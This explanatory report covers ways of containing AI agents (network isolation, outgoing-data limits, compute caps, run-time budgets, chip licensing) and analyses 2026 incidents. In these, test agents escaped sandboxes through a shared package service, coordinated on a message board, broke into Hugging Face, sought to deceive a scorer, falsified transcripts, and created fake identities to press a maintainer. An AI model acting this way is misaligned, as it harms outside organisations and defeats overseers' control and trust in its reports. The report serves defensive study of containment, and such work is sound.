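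The agency also wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping its program. Without the model, the agent cannot choose another step. But a program it has already started may keep running, and neither cut stops anything it has placed on an outside server.

### Why training and testing pull toward connection

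Isolation would be easier if AI companies only had to train models on a fixed collection of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes each, the tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which staff could carry into a building on a few hard disks.

Agents need more access because companies train and test them on work that involves other software. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave agents in its research containers a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It intended some tasks to run without internet access and allowed limited access for others. Containers got packages from public collections through an internal mirror, and internet content through a web cache with centrally managed rules. OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

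A lack of internet access can also make a task impossible. In May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally did this when it gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI later concluded that tasks no model had ever solved were a significant reason its agents began to probe their sandbox. A company that disconnects an agent therefore has to check that the agent can still do its task, because otherwise the stricter boundary may lead to more attempts to get through it.

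Some testers connect agents to the internet on purpose. AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests and switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It describes this as common practice in tests of the most advanced models. The results may be more realistic, but the network provides no containment. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Scientific American that people have wrongly grouped such cases with accidental connections and real escapes. He thinks they had a lack of monitoring in common.

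Everyday operations add further paths, as the consultant's line did at Davis-Besse. Many runs may read and write to the same storage, so code in one sandbox can leave files for code in another even if neither can reach the internet. Engineers also log in from offices and homes. Hypervisors, firewalls and accelerator drivers need updates, and an isolated cluster that receives them late keeps known flaws longer.

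### Limits on outgoing data

A company that needs a connection can still limit how much data leaves through it. This protects a model's weights because they take up so much space. The time needed to copy them out is

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × compressed fraction ÷ data allowed out per day.

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, if each is stored in one byte. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the weights, or 50 if they could be compressed to half their size. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the full terabyte would take about 13 minutes.

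The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. The limit also has to cover all outgoing connections together, since five links with separate limits of 10 gigabytes a day would let the terabyte out in 20 days. A limit on network traffic also does not stop a person from carrying the data out on a disk.

RAND, a research organization, set out five levels of security in its 2024 report on securing model weights. Its proposals for the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, included physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

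Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that it activated with the release of Claude Opus 4. The controls restricted outgoing traffic from the computing environments that held the model weights, and security systems could block unusual traffic that suggested a theft. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It gave no figure for the limits. It also reported, as a side benefit, that its staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

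How low a company can set a limit on outgoing data depends on what else the cluster does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 600 gigabytes at six bytes per word. A limit that allowed that much text would also allow a 1-terabyte model to be sent out in less than two days. Compressing the text would allow a lower limit, and a company can set a much lower one on research clusters that serve no customers.

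A limit on outgoing data is harder to raise when hardware enforces it than when software does. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can raise a limit set in a network gateway's software. A link whose hardware can carry only 1 megabit per second lets out at most about 11 gigabytes a day, no matter what the model or any other software does, and someone would have to replace equipment to raise that limit.

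But even a very low limit on data volume does little to prevent harm to outside systems. A stolen password or a command to delete a database can fit in a kilobyte, so an allowance of 10 gigabytes a day permits 10 million such messages. If a company cut the allowance to 10 megabytes a day, copying out the trillion-parameter model would take about 270 years, but an agent could still send 10,000 one-kilobyte commands daily. Protecting outside systems requires control over where messages go and what they can do when they arrive, since volume limits only protect the weights and other large files.

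### OpenAI's two layers of network isolation

After agents under test got out through a shared package service in July 2026, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from its research containers, then later removed the service from that environment. In August it described a longer-term redesign that assumes an intruder may take over a workload, a service or a whole computer.

OpenAI now requires risky or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict the code's network access, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. If code breaks out of its virtual machine and disables the inner controls, the outer layer should still limit which internal and external systems it can reach. OpenAI has also added controls to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary or opening a new path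 out.

High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides cached web content for specific tasks. OpenAI lets other research workloads use this service, for stored or live pages, only case by case. An agent can receive a stored page without a new request to an outside site, but a live fetch sends a request that might carry data. In both cases the agent's code communicates with a shared service, as it did with the package mirror. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services so that they can't be used to bypass the boundary.

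The new layers work however a model behaves, but it is harder to judge whether they are independent of each other. Placing them in different parts of the system helps if code takes over a single computer. It helps much less if one administrator account can change both layers, or if both run software with the same flaw, because both could then fail from the same cause (a common-mode failure).

OpenAI also warns that a boundary can weaken after it passes a test, because staff make mistakes and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to test the research environment regularly. These tools can search far more often than human testers could, but they make the testing depend partly on model behavior. If the testing model and the contained model have similar training, they may overlook the same gap, or the testing model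 may fail to report a gap it finds. Tests that do not rely on a model, such as trying to send data to a forbidden address from every sandbox, would separately check known paths.

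## What happened when AI agents were tested behind network isolation in 2026?

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through an internal package service. OpenAI redesigned its research network because of the attack.

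Two reports from August describe the incident, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on July 7 to July 13. Its three investigators, one of them from the safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from data the company supplied. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of events before July 7 depends almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

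### How the agents got out

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is common in such tests. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes used the same package service.

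Agents had been misusing that service for months. OpenAI later found that one had written a file to it as early as April 20. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, others found such notes and began leaving their own. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

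On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security alert followed the next day, but OpenAI did not stop the run. The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on July 4. While investigating, staff found an account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

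Agents reached the internet again on July 8 through a different flaw in the rebuilt service, and that evening one of them started a new message board there. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the board by the end of July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The message total is more reliable than most of its other figures because it comes from a copy of the board.

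On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. The break-in began the next day. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access in several of the company's computer clusters. They also downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, ten weeks after the first note on the original board.

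### Why the agents wanted to get out

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. According to METR, some of the unsolved tasks relied on flaws in real software that turned out not to be exploitable in the way the task required.

Within hours of starting the new board, the agents worked out how to generate valid flags without solving anything. But they believed that the test's automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions to the tasks. METR concludes instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

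METR also understands that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents expected. If so, the agents attacked an outside company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. An engineer who had read the task would have seen no reason for an agent to contact Hugging Face. A boundary's strength therefore shouldn't depend on how much a task seems to require outside access, because an agent may act on a mistaken belief about what it needs.

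### One service as both tool and boundary

OpenAI's ban on direct connections worked even after the sandbox failed. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there, but the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by going back to the package service.

That service was an exception to the ban, much like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse. It had to accept requests from the sandboxes and contact outside servers to fetch packages. Isolation therefore depended on the service never making any other kind of outside request for an agent. That is hard to guarantee in a complex program designed to distribute software. METR also notes that the program is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

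The network controls did not need the model's cooperation, but they did depend on the package service. A fault in that one program could remove the isolation of runs both from each other and from the internet, which made this a common-mode failure.

Losing the separation between runs made the path to the internet much easier to find. Suppose 20,000 agents work alone, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The earlier arithmetic for repeated attempts gives about an 86 percent chance that at least one succeeds. On average two would, without helping the other 19,998. If the agents share a message board, one that succeeds can tell all the others how. METR found that the tested agents also divided up research projects, and that some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Together they achieved things that no single agent could have.

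The agents could also change the network that was supposed to contain them. On July 19, agents took over a machine that ran the package service and then gained administrator control of the cluster around it. They read 956 stored passwords and keys and set up new connections that might have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

Some of those 956 secrets were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. If the agents had obtained these credentials before the alarm, they might have been able to interfere with the tool, though OpenAI does not report that they tried.

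### Why the July repairs did not last

The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Almost 12 hours later, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so anyone checking the repair that day would have thought it worked. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached a public website.

The repairs fixed particular flaws, but the service still sat between the sandboxes and the internet, so agents needed only one more flaw to reach the internet. Removing the shared credentials also did not stop agents from creating a new message board, because they could write messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages between agents were.

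Fixing known flaws one at a time is ordinary security practice, and it often works because attackers may need weeks to find the next flaw. Here they had less than two days, and part of that time passed before the cyber tests resumed.

The agents may also have been unusually well prepared. OpenAI trained the internal research model behind most of the attack during the period when the service was leaking. When the company later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the model probed its surroundings more as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded the model for succeeding this way. OpenAI thinks that rewarding communication between agents probably made a message board a more obvious idea to them later.

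A leak in a training environment can therefore do lasting damage. After staff close the leak, the model keeps the dispositions that the leak encouraged and has more practice at finding gaps in the next boundary. Two boundaries that share no hardware, software or passwords could still fail for the same reason if a model learned from the first how to get past the second.

A one-way link into the cluster, with packages loaded in advance, would have closed this path to the internet. But the agents could still have attacked OpenAI's own machines and exchanged messages through any storage they shared inside the cluster. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. Giving each run its own copy of the service and deleting that copy afterwards would address that problem, but it would require more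 computing and slow the tests.

### Anthropic's tests and the isolation that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. It began the search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic's AI model Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm.

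Anthropic's instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. Claude then got into the organizations' systems by basic means such as weak passwords. The models had no barrier to break, although Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment.

In Anthropic's view, the most serious damage came from an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

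In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in another exercise built by the same firm with the same kind of mistake. The July review had covered the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, but its search had missed some connected runs. The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, partly because Anthropic did not have a correct list of which tests were connected.

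Testers can easily detect this kind of failure by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. That attempt would have succeeded in all four of Anthropic's cases. The same check would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, because the network blocked direct connections. Testers would have had to attack the package service as persistently as the agents did to find its weakness.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

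Telling Claude that it had no internet access could not replace an actual boundary, and may have made matters worse. In July, Anthropic thought that this statement had led Claude to mistake real systems for parts of a simulation. By September, it had revised its view of how much this excused the models. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own kept attacking in most reruns.

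Anthropic now wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. This instruction is clearer and still applies if someone has made a configuration mistake, but it still depends on the model's learned tendency to obey.

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, since the models used simple techniques and the company saw no deliberate attempt to escape in the first three. However, the incidents cannot show whether a closed boundary would have held. In later simulations, Mythos 5 was more willing to leave its sandbox than any other model Anthropic tested. An agent could complete some of these simulations only by breaking out.

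Meta and Google also had incidents in tests at Irregular. A testing firm's mistakes can affect every developer that uses it, just as the flaws of one package service affected multiple OpenAI sandboxes.

OpenAI had another failure on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on domain names (the readable addresses that computers look up before they connect) and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had published its plans for stricter isolation less than four weeks earlier.

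### What agents did with open internet access

For comparison, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs from UK tests that deliberately allowed internet access. The runs involved seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

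Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are weak estimates of how often each model misbehaves, since AISI used only two exercises and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. Agents with internet access could communicate between runs without a shared internal service.

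Difficult tasks were part of the cause here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it, so fixing broken tasks would not remove the need for a boundary.

AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The agents at OpenAI did attack their surroundings. Agents may attack a sandbox when it blocks them from reaching a goal, which would fit this difference, but the models, tasks and instructions differed too much to prove it.

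An allowlist could have prevented some of this activity, such as one agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. If the list had included GitHub, where developers share code, an agent could still have proposed malicious changes to other people's projects there. To prevent this, the boundary would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block any request that creates an account or posts a message.

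In July, the activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

### Would the missing safeguards have stopped the agents?

OpenAI says its customers do not use models under these conditions. Its products have filters that block dangerous cyber requests, and the company says these filters would have flagged the ExploitGym activity. In preliminary experiments on a new version of the test, using the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's coding product cut the rate at which agents compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI checked.

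These results are a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an ordinary customer's agent. They are weaker evidence about future behavior, because OpenAI tested its own safeguards after the event, on behavior it already knew about. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when agents can share what they find. A single agent started the message board, and if the reduction had applied equally to the 1,200 agents on it, about 12 would have remained.

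All these safeguards also depend on how some model behaves. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that examined the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

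Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and scorers read.

These findings concern what other layers might have caught if the network had failed in the same way, and are not evidence about the network itself. To measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, a developer has to switch off some of those layers, so the isolation has to hold without them. The same problem arises with experimental models that never become products. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have run behind the full set of safeguards that customers get.

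## What can a cap on computing power prevent?

A compute cap limits the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and AI chips perform many trillions of them a second.

A "cap on computing power" can mean any of three limits. A cap on a training run restricts how much calculation goes into a new model. In a data center, the obvious place to enforce it is the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and records how long each job runs. A limit on cluster size restricts how many chips can work closely together, and the wiring between them can enforce it. A run-time budget applies once a model exists, and restricts how many tokens agents process, how many copies run at once, or how many hours they run. Usually the harness or the service that hosts the model tracks this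 use and stops an agent at the limit.

A building's power supply also limits how many chips it can run at once. A site with a 7-megawatt connection cannot run 70 megawatts of chips. But this restricts only the rate of calculation, so an operator willing to wait can still complete a very large run. The limit also loosens whenever new chips do more work per watt.

None of these limits needs the model's cooperation, but a model can influence some more easily than others. A scheduler runs under an administrator's account, and the agents at OpenAI gained administrator control of a cluster in July 2026. An agent with that access could try to raise its own limit, whereas rewiring a cluster takes a person in the building.

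### How much computing a large run takes

Four numbers determine the size of a training run:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds.

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40 percent utilization it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. This is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

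In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The order also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A new order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither measure sets a cap on computing power, since a developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that these rules rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

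A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling and networking, about as much as 60,000 American homes. At full power, they would use 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari gives about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for BLOOM, a language model from 2022. An electricity company would have to plan for such a load and would see it on its meters, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data center.

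But power use alone doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Climate simulations also draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms. Cloud companies can also look at network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers that use these records along with power data have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

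A developer could also use fewer chips for longer or spread them over many buildings. The chips at a site with 1,000 H100s need less than a megawatt, and 100 such sites could complete the run in a month if they could work together efficiently. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Only a small share of the industry's output would need tracking. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

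The case for caps rests largely on physical facts about compute. Drawing on work by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers, Ansari describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large runs need equipment and power that outsiders can notice, sellers and governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and regulators can base a rule on the number of FLOP. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

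A cap can also work before a dangerous model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) favors compute thresholds over tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The paper concedes that compute is only an indirect measure of risk.

### Limiting a cluster through its wiring

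Chips that train one model together have to communicate constantly. In a common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every batch, they exchange and average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. Running a finished model takes much less outside communication, because only the users' text and the model's answers have to pass in and out.

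Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to allow one activity and obstruct the other. They give the example of a data center divided into pods of 128 chips. Chips within a pod communicate at more than 400 gigabits per second, but the connection to other pods carries only about 1 megabit per second.

The calculation uses the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its gradients take up about 812 gigabytes, and Meta's chips finished a batch every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that only ran the model would take in about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much outside bandwidth. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange of gradients would take 75 days.

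Scher and Thiergart aimed to make large training runs about 100 times slower, which leaves a lot of room for better training methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite one such method from Google DeepMind, which used about 100 times less bandwidth to train models with similar performance, and they consider the long-term value of wiring limits increasingly doubtful.

Whether they are right depends on how strict the limit is. Sending a hundredth of the data would reduce the pod's needs from 131 gigabytes per second to 1.3. American export officials once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside a pod, which would hardly slow such a run. At 1 megabit per second, sending even a hundredth of the original gradients would take about 18 hours, while a whole batch at Meta took 6.2 seconds. This calculation covers only one way of dividing up the work, and Scher and Thiergart call their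 limits illustrative.

Training spread across separate sites also works over the ordinary internet, at least on a small scale. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. These runs don't establish that this method would work for the largest models.

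Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing anyone's code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest a visible switch that sets each pod to high or low bandwidth, with cameras and surprise inspections to ensure nobody changes it. But loading a new model at low bandwidth could take weeks, so they would let operators switch to high bandwidth occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and someone would have to control that exception.

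The limit also has to cover hidden connections. A small radio device as fast as a 5G phone could help link pods for training, so Scher and Thiergart consider enclosing each pod in metal that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups of chips. Someone trying to evade the limit might therefore need to tamper with only a small part of the cluster. Chips also break often enough that staff need a way to replace them without adding extra ones.

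Other equipment could enforce a more flexible limit on the number of connected chips. Management software already gives operators a detailed view of a cluster, and this may be enough to enforce a limit if the owner cooperates. But O'Gara and colleagues question whether it would work against an owner who wanted to cheat. A network switch also has information only about the devices connected directly to it. Enforcement inside the chips would avoid some of these gaps but has other problems.

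Because wiring is easy to change, a government could relax the limit if large training runs became safe, or remove it after abandoning an agreement.

### How a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less calculation. A cap that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year. One way to express this is effective compute, the amount of calculation that a run would have needed with the methods of some starting year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows ten times as much effective compute after

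years = log 10 ÷ log g.

Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gain at about sixfold a year. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

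| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed cap allows ten times the effective compute | H100s that could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in 30 days, two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | About 96,000 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | About 11,000 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | About 2,700 |
| 16 times | 10 months | About 380 |
| 60 times | 7 months | About 27 |

The last column assumes that each rate continues for two years, which is doubtful for the highest ones.

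The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and judged models by how well they predicted two standard collections of text. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also counted improvements from later training, including training that teaches models to reason at length. It fitted its trend line to the models that achieved the most with the least training compute. Its figure measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls.

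The higher estimate may be inflated, because newer models may have seen more material resembling the test questions, and models that reason at length use run-time compute that a count of training compute leaves out. But a regulator who wants to limit what a model can do has reason to care about later training and reasoning, even if they complicate the measurement.

The gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer methods at several scales. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested together made training only about eight times more efficient. At the scale of 2023's models, the gains were far larger. The switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of them (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better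 balance between a model's size and the amount of training text.

If progress continues in such jumps, the smooth rates in the table will be poor predictors of progress in any particular year. A cap might work well for several years and then become much less effective after a single discovery.

Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. But to enforce a lower cap, regulators would have to detect smaller runs, and they could no longer rely on a run's size to reveal it. If methods became sixteen times more efficient each year, then after two years a run that once needed 96,000 chips for a month would need about 380, which draw less power than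 a large supermarket.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems that automate AI research might improve their own software, making them better at research and speeding up the next improvement. If this could continue without more hardware, limits on hardware would not hold capabilities back. It is far from certain that it could, because research also requires compute for experiments. A cap on all the compute a company uses might therefore slow the process even when a cap on single training runs would not.

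Developers can also get around a cap without any new discovery. They could divide a large run into smaller ones that each stay below the limit, or split the work among several cloud companies so that none sees the total. To prevent this, a regulator has to count all the computing that contributed to a model, including earlier runs that produced parts of it.

Distillation makes this count harder. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with much less calculation. If the rule counts only the calculation used to train the small model, the total may fall well below the cap. But distillation requires a stronger model, and a cap that applied everywhere would limit the supply of new ones. If only one country had a cap, its developers could still distill models trained elsewhere.

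A developer can also get more from a model below the cap by letting it reason longer on each problem or try several answers at run time, instead of training a larger model. Ansari lists this among the known loopholes in compute thresholds, along with distillation, extra training of an existing model, and enlarging a model after its first training run.

### Budgets for agents that are already running

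The main argument against relying on training caps is that they limit scale but don't affect what an existing model does. Running a model takes little computation compared with training it, roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. If 20,000 agents each processed 10 million tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, together they would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/2,500 of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A cap designed for training would be far too high to stop them.

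Wiring limits don't help much here either, because they are designed to leave pods large enough to run a model. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that some of the best models needed only about ten chips to run. Restricting what a deployed model can do requires a limit on how much it is used.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence about such budgets. In its ExploitGym test, OpenAI gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working through a problem), some far larger than any available in its products. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the unauthorized message board.

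Difficulty also affected which tasks were discussed on the board. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of those discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

These results suggest that smaller budgets could prevent some misbehavior by giving agents less time to look for a workaround. When an agent uses up its budget, its task may be broken. A person could check the task before granting more time, since automatic extensions would give the longest runs to the agents with the most reason to cheat.

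But OpenAI designed the runs to measure hacking skill, not to test run-time caps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. Agents with impossible tasks never reached a natural stopping point and were likely to use more of their budget. Longer runs also gave agents more time to come across the board, which was growing by the hour. According to METR, OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, when the board already held much more. A better test would assign budgets at random, include both solvable and impossible tasks, and keep the agents from communicating.

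The agents also found ways to pool their budgets. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent passed on its notes so the newcomer could continue the work. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of the work assignments on the board while it was active.

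Some agents also looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments for the group. An agent close to its limit had less to lose if an experiment ruined its own task. A cap on each agent therefore limits what a group can do only if the agents can't share their work.

Time limits have the same problem. Some agents ran for several days, and the break-in at Hugging Face began about 54 hours after the board's first message. A 24-hour limit would have ended the first agent's run before the break-in, but its notes would have stayed on the board for agents launched later.

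A cap on the number of copies makes it less likely that any agent finds a way out. In the earlier example of 20,000 agents working alone, running only 200 would cut the chance of at least one success from about 86 percent to about 2 percent. But running 100 batches of 200 would bring the chance back to about 86 percent, and if anything carries over between batches, a single success can help every later agent.

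Ending the runs seemed to work. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because they had not discussed running out of budget together. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The shutdown may not explain the whole decline, because the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped them deceive the scorer.

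## How would a chip that needs a license to run work?

OpenAI can end its agents' runs because it controls the computers they use. A regulator, a foreign government or the company that sold the chips usually has no such control over a data center. Offline licensing would give an outside party some control, because a chip would run at full speed only for the amount of work that party had authorized with a signed license. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such licenses "operating licenses" and compares them to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing in their plan for a worldwide pause on large training runs.

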